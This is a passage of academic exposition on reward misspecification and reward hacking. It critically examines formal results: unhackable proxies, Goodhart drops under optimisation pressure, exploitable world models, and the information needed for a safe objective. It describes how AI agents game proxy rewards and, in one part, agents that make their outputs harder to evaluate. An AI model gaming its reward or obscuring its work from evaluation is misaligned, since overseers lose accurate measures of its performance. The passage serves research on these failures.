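In the reviews NeurIPS published of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), the referees disagreed about how significant the results were. One thought Theorem 2 was close to a tautology, since it says that going far enough must eventually do harm unless one can go that far without doing harm. The same referee thought the result depended heavily on the assumption of strictly increasing functions. The meta-review favoured the paper for "formalizing accepted lore", despite doubts about whether it applied to real systems. That seems about right, since few people would find the conclusion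 surprising, but the compactness condition makes it possible to say where it holds and where it doesn't.

### Two remedies and what they need

The first remedy is to hold the unmentioned attributes fixed. If the proxy is true utility with those attributes set at their starting values, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. This is safe but may produce no gain. At (1, 1, 7, 7), the whole budget of 100 is in use, so fixing diversity and well-being at 7 leaves no room for revenue and engagement to rise. Both could rise to 5 if the starting point were (1, 1, 5, 5).

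The remedy also needs a robot that can avoid affecting things nobody has listed. One referee argued that even if the robot could do this, holding those things constant might be a mistake in a world that changes by itself. If one of them is the height of a growing tree, the robot has to keep cutting the tree.

The second remedy is to let the human send a new proxy, or an order to stop, at regular intervals. This isn't enough by itself, because in the worst case the robot destroys a huge amount of some unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the human can react. The only safe policy is then to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* robot, which reduces an unmentioned attribute only as much as the gain in the proxy requires. They also assume that U is concave and C is convex, and that the robot moves slowly compared with the human's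 reactions.

By Theorem 3, the proxy should include the J attributes with the highest current sensitivities. Close enough to the current state, every gain in proxy utility is then a gain in true utility. In the example, the proxy should start with revenue and engagement, and the human should stop the robot at (5, 5, 5, 5), which happens to be the best feasible state. In general, the guarantee ends once the J + 1 highest sensitivities are equal, which may happen at a state much worse than the best feasible one.

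A referee objected that the human would have to know the true utility function to find the most sensitive attributes, and could then give that function to the robot. The objection is a little too strong, since ranking the attributes in one state takes less knowledge than writing down the whole function. But people often don't know which neglected attribute matters most, which was the original difficulty.

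Combining the two remedies reaches the best state. The human mentions only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the rest fixed. Starting from (1, 1, 7, 7), the robot first trades diversity for revenue, reaching (5, 1, 5, 7), and then well-being for engagement, reaching (5, 5, 5, 5). This result requires the assumptions behind both remedies and a robot that doesn't interfere with the updates.

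### Measured and unmeasured tasks

Economists had studied a similar problem three decades earlier, with effort in place of resources. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) begin *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* with the argument over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure.

One of their results concerns a homeowner and a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not the builder's care and courtesy, and a job done without any care is worth nothing. The builder doesn't mind working up to a certain number of hours. If the homeowner pays any bonus for punctuality, the builder puts all the hours into punctuality and none into care. With a fixed wage, the builder has no reason to prefer one task to the other and will divide the hours as the homeowner asks.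 The best contract therefore has no bonus, even though the homeowner could measure punctuality and the builder would respond to a bonus for it.

This suggests rewarding the measurable things less, a remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell don't consider. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a self-driving car may need weaker rewards for speed to learn cooperative driving. The fixed wage is harder to apply to reinforcement learning. It works because the builder is willing to follow instructions and do some work without extra pay, whereas a reinforcement learning agent with a constant reward has nothing to learn from.

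Holmstrom and Milgrom also allow for tasks that help each other. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking, there is more reason to reward test scores. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, attributes can only compete for resources.

### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multi-task model to AI systems trained with an evaluation signal. They start from five axioms:

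- The quality of the output has N dimensions, with N at least 2.
- The evaluation has only K dimensions, with K less than N.
- The agent responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has a limited amount of effort, B, to divide among the dimensions.
- With T tools that can be combined, N is at least T plus a fixed share of the number of pairs of tools.

The principal gives dimension i a weight wᵢ, and the evaluation gives each dimension it covers a reward weight rᵢ. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the evaluation, rather than the principal's own goals, drives the agent's behaviour. The agent behaves as if it weighted covered dimensions by λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ and uncovered ones by only (1 − λ)wᵢ.

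Their first proposition uses the first four axioms to show that uncovered dimensions never get more effort than the principal would like, and that the overall result is worse than the best possible. This distortion is inevitable in the model, but an invented example shows that it need not be large. Suppose there are two dimensions of equal value and only one is covered, with w = 1, r = 1, a budget of 10, λ = 1/2, and quality equal to the square root of effort. The best split is 5 and 5, but the agent puts 8 into the covered dimension and 2 into the other, which lowers total quality from 4.47 to 4.24, or by about 5 percent.

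The proposition also depends on the formula for the weights, which goes beyond the axioms and gives some dimensions no reward. An evaluation can have fewer dimensions than the output without ignoring any of them. In the example, a single score that added up both qualities would have K = 1 and N = 2, and an agent that maximised it would choose 5 and 5.

The second proposition is about agents with tools. If every pair of tools adds a dimension, 10 tools add at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools at least 5,050. The share of dimensions that evaluation covers falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools.

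Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking gets worse without bound, but this doesn't follow. Their first proposition contains no comparison between levels of coverage, and in the example the loss can shrink as coverage falls. With 100 equally valued dimensions and the same weights as before, the loss is about 5 percent when the evaluation covers 50 of them and about half a percent when it covers one, because the agent's remaining concern for the principal's goals then directs nearly all its effort. The loss grows only if one assumes that the few covered dimensions carry more and more of the reward.

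They also propose an index for predicting which dimensions an agent will favour, the agent's weight on each dimension divided by the principal's. One can often compute the agent's weights from a reward model, but the principal's weights have to come from experts or user studies, which may miss the same things the evaluation missed.

All of this belongs to what Wang and Huang call the *Goodhart regime*, in which the agent shifts effort towards whatever a fixed evaluation covers. In the *Campbell regime*, the agent also spends effort on making its output harder to evaluate, so the evaluation covers less. (Manheim and Garrabrant use Campbell's name differently, for an agent that anticipates how a regulator will select.) Wang and Huang conjecture that agents enter the Campbell regime once their capability passes a threshold, but their partial argument for this has an unproved step. They also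 conjecture that there might be a "capability trap" just above the threshold, where a more capable agent leaves the principal worse off.

### How many bits a safe objective takes

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. Their analysis does not use a list of attributes. They cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell among work that describes dangerous scenarios but leaves unclear whether people could easily avoid them.

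Their objectives are *consequentialist*, meaning that reward depends only on the outcome, not on the actions that led to it. They define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The *contemporary value* is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the true reward. An untrained robot that falls over and lies there performs roughly at this level. The *primordial value* is the best expected true reward from maximising a reward function unrelated to the true one. A superintelligent robot that did this might rearrange the world at random, so this value is usually much lower. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold v between the two, so the term covers anything sufficiently worse than doing nothing useful.

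Theorem 1 of their paper gives a minimum for the information that a safe proxy contains about the true reward:

bits ≥ (1/p) × [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))]

Here q is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, and p is an upper limit on the probability, averaged over environments, that a capable agent aiming for any single outcome could bring it about. The expression in brackets grows as safe outcomes get rarer. The factor 1/p appears because a given safe outcome may be out of the agent's reach, so the proxy has to identify many alternatives.

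With v = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which is too little to be an obstacle. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for a coding agent that runs an energy grid, specifying one outcome might take terabytes and a sufficient plan might list millions or billions of outcomes. Just identifying a safe outcome would take a terabyte only if the safe share of all outcomes were one in a number with over two trillion digits. A share that small isn't absurd, because nearly all random strings of data are noise. But nobody has measured it, and how much the theorem matters in practice depends on it.

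The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent of each other and of what is attainable. Learning that one blackout is bad would then not help predict the reward of a nearly identical blackout. The second theorem relaxes this assumption by grouping outcomes into cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same reward, and rewards are independent between cells. The formula stays the same, except that p now refers to cells. If the agent could reach even one cell in half of all environments, the minimum in the example above would drop to under five bits.

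Marklund and colleagues reply that similar outcomes tend to be attainable together or not at all, so a cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome in it. This seems doubtful for a cell as broad as "the grid keeps running", which a capable agent could probably bring about one way or another almost anywhere.

Their third theorem, Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. The agent maximises λ times the proxy reward, minus a penalty for departing from the best uninformed policies. If those policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out, then for any limit on the number of bits, however small, some proxy within the limit and some λ let the agent do better than the contemporary value. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find that λ or to estimate how much better the agent will do.

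## Unhackable proxies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gave conditions under which an incomplete proxy is disastrous. Skalse and colleagues ask when a proxy can never mislead. Reinforcement learning often stops at policies far from optimal and sometimes jumps to very different behaviour without warning, so they make no assumption about the path that training takes. They therefore compare pairs of policies, not just the best policy for the proxy.

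### Hackable pairs

Two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, are *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such policies exist, the reward functions are *unhackable*. The two rewards in the boat race are hackable, because circling has a higher proxy return than racing (3 against 2) and a lower true return (0 against 2). Ties don't make rewards hackable, so if two policies have the same true return, the proxy can rank them either way.

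Some related terms:

- Two reward functions are *equivalent* on a set of policies if they put the policies in the same order, including ties.
- A reward function is *trivial* on a set if every policy in the set has the same return.
- R₂ is a *simplification* of R₁ if it keeps every tie, never reverses a ranking, and turns at least one strict ranking into a tie. If it makes all the policies tie, the simplification is trivial too.

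Equivalent reward functions are always unhackable, and a trivial reward function is unhackable with respect to any other. Neither fact helps a designer much, because an equivalent proxy has to rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, and a trivial one gives the agent nothing to learn from. Designers therefore need to know whether a proxy can be unhackable without being trivial or equivalent to the true reward.

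All these definitions depend only on how the policies are ranked, so they would treat a reversal caused by noise the same as one caused by an extreme state or by tampering.

### Three rooms to clean

The paper's main example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy is a choice of which rooms to clean, and its return is the sum of the rewards for those rooms. The true reward is 1 for each room, or (1, 1, 1). One proxy leaves out the kitchen, and another rewards only the attic.

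| Rooms cleaned | True return | Proxy (1, 1, 0) | Proxy (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The proxy (1, 1, 0) is unhackable here. To raise it, the robot has to clean at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, which adds at least 1 to the true return. Skipping the kitchen subtracts at most 1, so the true return cannot fall. The proxy (1, 0, 0) is hackable, since cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms on the proxy (1 to 0) but lower on the true reward (1 to 2).

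A proxy can also assign equal value to rooms that differ in true value. If the true reward is (1, 1.5, 2), the proxy (1, 1, 1) is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any one room. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, it outweighs the attic and bedroom together, and the proxy becomes hackable. As a rule of thumb, Skalse and colleagues suggest that a proxy can leave out details as long as they matter less in total than any single detail it keeps. They found no simple exact rule, so one has to compare the sets of rooms.

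The blurred proxy (1, 1, 1) is a simplification of (1, 1.5, 2) because it only creates ties. If (1, 1, 1) is instead the true reward, a proxy that leaves out the kitchen doesn't meet the definition of a simplification, because the attic and the kitchen tie on the true reward but not on the proxy. If the kitchen were worth only 0.5, leaving it out would be a simplification.

So far the robot has always cleaned a fixed set of rooms. Suppose it can also act at random, and it cleans the attic half the time and nothing otherwise. Compared with cleaning only the kitchen, this policy has a higher return on the proxy (1, 1, 0), 0.5 against 0, but a lower true return, 0.5 against 1, so the pair that was unhackable is now hackable. The blurred proxy becomes hackable too. If the robot always cleans the attic and also cleans the bedroom one time in five, its proxy return is 1.2 and its true return is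 1.3, whereas cleaning only the kitchen gives a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 2.

### Why linearity leaves so little room

The same is true in every finite MDP. A set of policies is *open* if any sufficiently small change to the action probabilities of any policy in the set gives another policy in the set. By Theorem 1, if a set of policies contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on the whole set are equivalent on the whole set. The theorem applies to the set of all stochastic policies, because the policies that give every action a positive probability form an open set.

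The proof is easiest to picture on the boat's triangle of occupancy measures. Expected return is linear in the occupancy measure, so the points with a given true return lie on a straight line across the triangle, and the lines for different returns are parallel. The same goes for the proxy. Now pick a policy in the open set and draw its two lines, one for each reward. Small changes to its action probabilities can move its occupancies a little in any direction within the triangle. (This step needs a proof of its own. It relies on every action having a positive probability, since changing what the boat would do in a state it never visits doesn't move its occupancies at all.)

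If the two lines cross, they divide the nearby policies into four wedges. In one wedge, the true return is lower than at the crossing point and the proxy return is higher, so the pair is hackable. The pair is also hackable if the lines coincide but the two returns rise on opposite sides. It can be unhackable only if the lines coincide and both returns rise on the same side. All the other lines are parallel to these, so the two rewards then order all policies the same way, even those far from the starting point.

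In the boat race, the lines cross. For any policy inside the triangle, shifting a hundredth of the weight from racing to circling raises the proxy return by 0.01 and lowers the true return by 0.02.

A linear return cannot count a difference in one situation and leave it out in another. Suppose the robot's designers don't mind whether it cleans the attic as long as the other rooms are clean. To express this they have to set the attic's reward to 0, but then the robot also gets nothing for cleaning the attic when the other rooms are dirty. Other kinds of function don't have this limit. In a later forum summary, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse gives the example of tanh, which rises everywhere, and ReLU, which is 0 for negative numbers and rises only after that. ReLU gives all negative numbers the same value, yet the two functions never rank a pair of numbers in opposite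 order.

A shorter proof works for the set of all policies, including those with memory. Suppose two non-trivial rewards, R₁ and R₂, are unhackable. Then some policy is best on both, and some policy is worst on both. Suppose the agent tosses a weighted coin once, at the start, and follows the best policy if it lands heads and the worst if it lands tails. Any policy π has the same return on R₁ as this mixed policy with some probability of heads α, and the same return on R₂ as the mixed policy with some probability of heads β. If α and β were different, a mixed policy with a probability between them would have a higher return than π on one reward and a lower return on the other, which unhackability rules out. So α and β are equal, and both rewards order the policies by that number.

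This argument seems to work for policies without memory too, although Skalse and colleagues write that it doesn't, because the agent has to remember the toss. In a hallway, for example, choosing a direction once is different from choosing again at every step. But any mixture of two occupancy measures is also the occupancy measure of some policy without memory, as with the boat that stays on the Track with probability 2/3, and returns depend only on the occupancy measure. The longer proof is still necessary for smaller sets of policies.

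The paper's abstract in the conference proceedings, where it is titled *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), says that two reward functions can be unhackable on all stochastic policies only "if one of them is constant". This omits equivalent rewards. Doubling every reward, for example, gives an unhackable proxy that isn't constant. "Constant" also has to refer to the return, not the reward function. Suppose the boat gets 0 for staying on the Track, 1 for moving to the Lagoon, −1 for staying there and −2 for moving back. This reward varies, but with γ at 1/2 every policy has a return of 0.

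### Good policies and nearly deterministic ones

A designer might hope that the reversals involve only policies that no sensible training method would produce. Skalse and colleagues consider two restricted sets of policies. The first contains policies whose return is within some ε of the best. The second contains nearly deterministic policies, which in every state take some action with probability at least δ, where δ is below 1.

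The set of nearly optimal policies and the set of policies that take their usual action at least 99 percent of the time both contain open sets, so Theorem 1 applies to both. A policy that is nearly optimal with some margin to spare stays nearly optimal after small changes to all its action probabilities. Likewise, a policy that takes its usual action 99.5 percent of the time still meets the 99 percent requirement after small changes. For example, a boat that leaves the Track with probability 0.9 percent at each step has a higher proxy return than one that leaves with probability 0.5 percent (2.018 against 2.010) but a lower true return (1.964 against 1.980), assuming that both stay in the Lagoon once they get there. As the forum summary points out, the theorem also applies to the set of policies close to a given policy.

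These reversals may be tiny, however. Among boat policies within 0.1 of the best proxy return, the true return ranges only from 0 to 0.2. The theorem guarantees that the two rewards disagree somewhere in the set, but puts no lower limit on how much the disagreement costs. (All these policies are bad compared with racing, but one can't discover that by comparing them with each other.)

### Finite sets and a missing condition

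Theorem 1 doesn't apply to a finite set of policies, such as the deterministic policies of a finite MDP. By Theorem 2, as originally published, if a finite policy set has at least two different occupancy measures, then for every reward R₁ there is a non-trivial R₂ that is unhackable with R₁ but not equivalent to it. The proof gradually changes R₁ into −R₁, which reverses every strict ranking. A ranking has to pass through a tie before it can reverse, so stopping at the first new tie gives a reward that is not equivalent to R₁ but reverses none of its strict rankings.

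This fails if all the policies tie at the same moment. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* that the theorem also requires that the occupancy measures not all lie on one straight line. With only two policies, for example, any second reward ranks them the same way as R₁ (equivalent), the opposite way (hackable) or equally (trivial). The same problem can occur with more policies. The boat's coin policy mixes racing and circling, so its return is always between theirs, and any reward that makes racing and circling tie makes all three tie. The original proof assumed that there were too few trivial rewards to block the path from R₁ to −R₁, but when the occupancy measures lie on a line, every such path crosses a trivial reward.

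Bhamidipaty and colleagues call the correction minor, and it is, since most sets of policies that anyone would care about satisfy the condition.

Theorem 3 gives a test for whether a reward has a non-trivial simplification on a finite set Π. A simplification has to keep all the existing ties, and each independent tie removes one direction in which the new reward could differ from the old one. If only one direction remains, the new reward can only be a multiple of the old one, which is no use: a positive multiple is equivalent, a negative one reverses everything, and zero is trivial. So at least two directions have to remain:

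dim(Z₁ ∪ … ∪ Zₘ) ≤ dim(F(Π)) − 2

Here F(Π) is the set of occupancy measures, and each Z contains the differences in occupancy between policies that tie with each other.

The boat's true returns for racing, circling and shuttling are 2, 0 and 0. A simplification would have to keep the tie between circling and shuttling and add another, which would make all three tie, so no non-trivial simplification exists. The formula gives this answer if the triangle counts as two-dimensional, because the one tie uses up one dimension, and 1 is more than 2 − 2. But Skalse and colleagues define dimension as the number of linearly independent vectors, which is 3 for the triangle, and the formula then wrongly implies that a non-trivial simplification exists. "Dimension" should probably mean the dimension of the flat surface that contains the points. The same slip affects their Corollary 3, which states that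 a non-trivial simplification exists whenever there are at least two policies and all have different returns. This fails for exactly two policies, because the only possible tie is the trivial one.

If an infinite policy set contains no open set, a pair of true and proxy rewards can be hackable or unhackable on it. Suppose policies A, B and C have true returns of 2, 1 and 0 and proxy returns of 1, 0 and 0. If the agent can choose A or any mixture of B and C, the pair is unhackable. If it can choose B or any mixture of A and C, the pair is hackable, because a mixture with a quarter of A has a higher proxy return than B (0.25 against 0) but a lower true return (0.5 against 1).

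According to the forum summary, the result for finite sets is "unlikely to be very helpful in practice", because the new reward is essentially a slightly perturbed copy of the old one. This is plausible for large sets. An MDP with 10 states and 4 actions has over a million deterministic policies, so many of them will have nearly the same return. A very small change to the reward is then enough to create the first new tie, so a designer who could produce such a proxy would already know the true reward almost exactly.

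### Possible reversals and actual harm

Skalse and colleagues describe their own definition as "arguably too strict", and their main worry is its symmetry. Swapping the true reward and the proxy doesn't change whether the pair is hackable, although training optimizes only the proxy. Suppose a robot learning to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change instead. Solving climate change would have a lower proxy return than ordinary dishwashing but a far higher true return, so the pair is hackable. But the robot is very unlikely to find that policy, and training that moves away from it isn't a concern.

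Requiring the proxy to rise during training doesn't remove the symmetry, because any hackable pair of policies gives a sequence in which the proxy rises and the true reward falls. Such a pair matters only if training would visit the policies in that order. Simple behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return is more worrying, because it can appear early, lead people to trust the proxy, and then disappear as training continues. The paper suggests weighting reversals by how likely training is to encounter them, or counting only those where the true returns differ by more than some ε, and leaves both to later work.

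Hackability means that optimising the proxy can reduce the true return, not that it will. With the robot's proxy (1, 1, 0), the pair is hackable once random policies are allowed. But a robot that maximises this proxy cleans the attic and the bedroom and may or may not clean the kitchen, for a true return of at least 2. If it started out cleaning nothing, training has helped. Experiments also suggest that hackable proxies don't always lead to hacking. In 2022, Pan and colleagues optimised hand-made proxies in nine settings and found reward hacking in five. By the logic of Theorem 1, the proxies in the other four were presumably hackable too.

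Later papers don't always keep this distinction. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) credit the 2022 paper with formalising reward hacking as the regime in which optimising the proxy strictly lowers the true return. The 2022 abstract describes reward hacking informally as optimisation that leads to poor true performance, but the paper's formal definition involves no optimisation. It requires only that two policies exist that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders.

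Hackability also only compares policies with each other, so it doesn't measure whether a policy is better or worse than having no agent. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, make a similar objection to theoretical results that measure an agent against the best possible performance, because an agent can fall short of the best and still do good. They propose comparing it with a *baseline value*, the true return if nobody deploys an agent. In the cleaning example, the proxy (1, 0, 0) is hackable, but no policy can fall below the baseline if nobody else would have cleaned the house, because the robot can't make it dirtier.

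The definition has nevertheless been easy to reuse. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) applies it to language models, where a policy assigns probabilities to possible responses and its return is the average reward of a response to a random prompt. This has the same mathematical form as the cleaning robot example, but with a vast number of sets of rooms. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also calls the definition strict, and avoids the problem by limiting the set to two policies: a reference policy and the best policy for a repaired proxy. Unhackability then means only that if one of the two has a higher proxy return, it doesn't have a lower true return. This helps someone choose between them, but guarantees nothing about the intermediate policies during training.

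### Narrow tasks and broad values

Skalse and colleagues argue that designers cannot safely reward a narrow task, such as cleaning, without describing everything else people care about. A reward for the narrow task is a proxy for people's broad values, but is neither trivial nor equivalent to them, so the two are hackable on the set of all policies. They conclude that reward functions must capture broad human values or "risk being hacked". Since that may be intractable, they think methods other than maximising a reward may be more promising.

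The first step follows from Theorem 1 if broad values can be written as a reward function of the kind the theorem covers, which some scholars doubt. The practical conclusion is much weaker. A proxy can fail the test because of a reversal that makes almost no difference, or because of a policy that training would never reach, and the narrowness of the task doesn't determine which. The paper cautions against drawing strong conclusions, but later says that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". It doesn't follow from a reward being hackable that it can't be safely optimized. The theorem does show that nobody can certify a narrow reward as safe just by comparing it with the true reward, without knowing something about the policies or the training.

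An appendix to the same paper shows, however, that any policy is optimal under some reward function, such as one that gives 0 for every action the policy might take and −1 for every other action. If the policy is deterministic, it is the only optimal one. So a reward that contains no information about broad values can still have a safe optimum, even though it is hackable. This approach requires that the designer already know a safe policy and that training get close to the optimum.

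Skalse and colleagues list alternatives that include imitation learning, constrained reinforcement learning and quantilization. Quantilization would not make a pair of rewards unhackable, because the set of policies close to a trusted one still contains an open set. It protects by limiting how large the loss can be, which their definition doesn't measure. More practically, they recommend training a policy on a learned reward in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before deployment.

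### World models

An agent can also go wrong because it mispredicts what its actions do. A *world model* is a learned transition rule, which an agent can use to plan or practise without acting in the real environment. MuZero, for example, plays Go, chess and Atari games by planning with a learned model. Bhamidipaty and colleagues adapt the 2022 definition to world models. They keep the reward fixed and compare the learned transition rule with the real one. The two rules are *exploitable* if some policy has a higher return than another under the learned rule but a lower return under the real one.

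The geometric proof of Theorem 1 doesn't carry over to two transition rules. It compares two rewards in one environment, where each policy has a single occupancy measure and both returns are linear in it. Under two transition rules, the same policy has two different occupancy measures, so there is no common triangle on which to draw both sets of lines.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore work with the action probabilities directly. Return isn't linear in these probabilities, but it is smooth, so at each policy it has a direction of steepest increase. If the two returns have different directions at some policy, a small step can raise one and lower the other. If the directions agree everywhere in an open set, a longer argument shows that both returns rank all policies the same way. The conclusion is the same as before, including for nearly optimal and nearly deterministic policies, and the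 proof also gives the 2022 theorem as a special case.

Theorem 2's result for rewards on finite policy sets does not carry over to world models, because some finite sets have no world model that is unexploitable without being equivalent. In one example, there are two states, each with a right action that earns the agent 1 and a wrong action that earns 0. The set contains three policies: always right, always wrong, and right in only one of the states. If the starting state is random, the third policy's return is strictly between the other two under any transition rule, so all world models are equivalent on this set.

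They then relax the definition, much as the 2022 paper had suggested for rewards. Two models are *ε-exploitable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite order and each model puts the gap at more than ε. Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest difference between the two models' predictions for any state and action, measured by total variation distance (the most that the probability of any event can differ). Then the models are not ε-exploitable on any set of policies as long as 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that count, is at most

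H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, this *safe horizon* is 11 steps. The proof that the limit is exact uses an agent that gets a reward of 1 per step in a good state. One action keeps it there, and the other has a 1 percent chance of sending it to a state that gives no reward forever. The world model swaps the two actions. At a horizon of 11 steps, the safe action is worth 11 and the risky one 10, so the gap is exactly 1 in each model. At a horizon of 101 steps, the same 1 percent error makes the values 101 and 50.5.

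For long horizons, H is roughly the square root of ε/δ, so planning ten times further ahead requires a model about a hundred times more accurate. Reward errors build up more slowly. If the proxy and the true reward never differ by more than d per step, adding the two inequalities in the definition shows that no reversal can exceed d/(1 − γ) on both rewards. A tenfold longer horizon therefore requires only a tenfold smaller error.

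## True reward that rises and then falls

Whether two rewards are hackable doesn't depend on the order in which training visits policies. Karwowski and colleagues (ICLR 2024) instead study the sequence of policies that training on a proxy produces. They check whether true reward rises and then falls, as they take Goodhart's law to predict. The fall is called the *Goodhart drop*.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) had already measured this curve in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges, trained a proxy reward model on its labels, and optimised against the proxy. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the result as a hill whose peak position depends on the size of the proxy model, the amount of preference data, and the penalty for departing from the original language model.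 Karwowski and colleagues asked whether the same thing happens in other kinds of environment, and why.

### Angle, pressure and drop height

A reward function can be drawn as an arrow with one coordinate for each state-action pair. Part of the arrow doesn't affect how policies rank. For example, adding 1 to every reward adds the same amount to every policy's return. Projecting the arrow onto the flat surface that contains the occupancy measures removes this part. The *projected angle* between two rewards is the angle between their projected arrows. It is 0 exactly when the rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 180 degrees when one order is the reverse of the other.

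*Optimisation pressure* measures how hard training pushes on the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues start from a regularisation strength α, which can be any positive number, and define the pressure as λ = e^(−α). At a pressure near 0 the policy is almost uniformly random, and at a pressure near 1 it is almost optimal for the proxy. They use two ways of producing the policies in between:

- *Maximal causal entropy*: the policy maximises the expected return of R(s, a) + αH(π(s)), where H is the Shannon entropy of the policy's choice in state s. The policy therefore gets a bonus for staying random.
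- *Boltzmann rationality*: the probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(Q\*(s, a)/α), where Q\* is the best expected return available after taking that action.

Suppose two actions have Q\* values of 1 and 0. With α = 1 (λ = 0.37), the Boltzmann policy picks the better action 73 percent of the time. With α = 0.1 (λ = 0.90), it picks that action more than 99.9 percent of the time.

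Finally, they rescale returns so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1. The *normalised drop height* is the highest true return at any pressure minus the true return at full pressure. If the true return peaks at 0.8 and ends at 0.5, the height is 0.3. (The Karwowski and colleagues preprint, and an appendix in both versions, subtract the other way round, which makes every drop negative. Only the size matters here.)

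They state that the height is non-zero only if the true reward first rises and then falls. This isn't quite right, because the height is also positive when the true reward falls from the start. The height also doesn't show whether training did more harm than good, because it compares the final true reward with its peak, not with its starting value.

### Where the path bends

The explanation for the drop assumes that training moves through the polytope of occupancy measures by *steepest ascent*. At each point, it changes the occupancy measure in whichever direction raises the proxy return fastest.

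In the interior of the polytope, every action has positive probability, so no constraint bends the path and it runs straight in the direction of the projected proxy reward vector. If the angle between this vector and the projected true reward vector is below 90 degrees, the true return rises throughout this stretch.

Eventually the path meets a face of the polytope, where the probability of some action in some state reaches zero. The path then bends and continues along the face in the direction that still raises the proxy fastest. This new direction can be more than 90 degrees away from the true reward, in which case the true return starts to fall. The path may meet several more faces before it reaches a policy that is optimal for the proxy, and the true return can start to fall at any of these bends.

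The true return doesn't have to fall. At the first face, it can fall only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to the face, so a close proxy is less likely to cause a drop. By Proposition 3, the slope of the proxy along the path never increases, so the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular is smaller at later faces. A smaller disagreement between the rewards can then cause a fall, which is why drops become more likely as pressure increases. The boundary causes the fall here, much as the edge of the ball does in Garrabrant's extremal example.

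### Two states and two actions

The paper illustrates this with a small MDP in which γ is 0.9 and the agent starts in either state with equal probability. In state 1, action a usually keeps the agent there, and action b usually takes it to state 2. In state 2, action a leads to either state with equal probability, and action b has such a low reward that no good policy uses it.

| Reward | State 1, a | State 1, b | State 2, a | State 2, b |
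|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.170 | 0.228 | 0.538 | 0.064 |
| Nearer proxy | 0.248 | 0.196 | 0.467 | 0.089 |
| Farther proxy | 0.325 | 0.165 | 0.396 | 0.114 |

The nearer proxy is halfway between the other two rewards. Its projected angle to the true reward works out at about 15 degrees, against about 40 degrees for the farther proxy. (The paper's text has these the wrong way round.)

Under the true reward, moving to state 2 is worthwhile, so the best policy takes b in state 1 and a in state 2, for a true return of 4.2. The farther proxy gives nearly as much reward in state 1 as in state 2, so its best policy takes a everywhere and mostly stays in state 1. That policy has a proxy return of 3.4 but a true return of only 2.5.

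Suppose training on the farther proxy follows steepest ascent from the random policy, which has a return of about 2.5 on both rewards. On the straight stretch, the agent learns to avoid the low-reward action in state 2, which increases both returns. When the probability of that action reaches zero, the true return is about 3.4 and the proxy return about 3.25. After that, only the choice of action in state 1 can still change, and the best action there differs between the two rewards. Continuing to the proxy's optimum raises the proxy return by about 0.15 but lowers the true return by about 0.9, roughly back to its starting value. The normalised drop height is about 0.3.

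With the nearer proxy the path meets the same edge but turns the other way, and the true return continues to rise to 4.2.

### A drop in one case out of five

To see how common drops are, Karwowski and colleagues ran a large grid of simulations in four kinds of environment:

- Gridworlds from 2×2 to 14×14, where the agent moves between squares.
- Cliff worlds from 2×2 to 9×9, which are similar but have a bottom row the agent can slip into.
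- Random MDPs with 2 to 512 states, 2 to 4 actions and random transitions.
- Trees with a depth of 2 to 9, in which half the leaves end the run and the other half lead back to the root.

They also varied the discount factor and how many of the rewards were zero. For each environment, they drew two random reward functions, called one the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to get ten proxies, which ranged from close to the true reward to unrelated to it. This produced 30,400 data points, and the true reward dropped in 19.3 percent of them.

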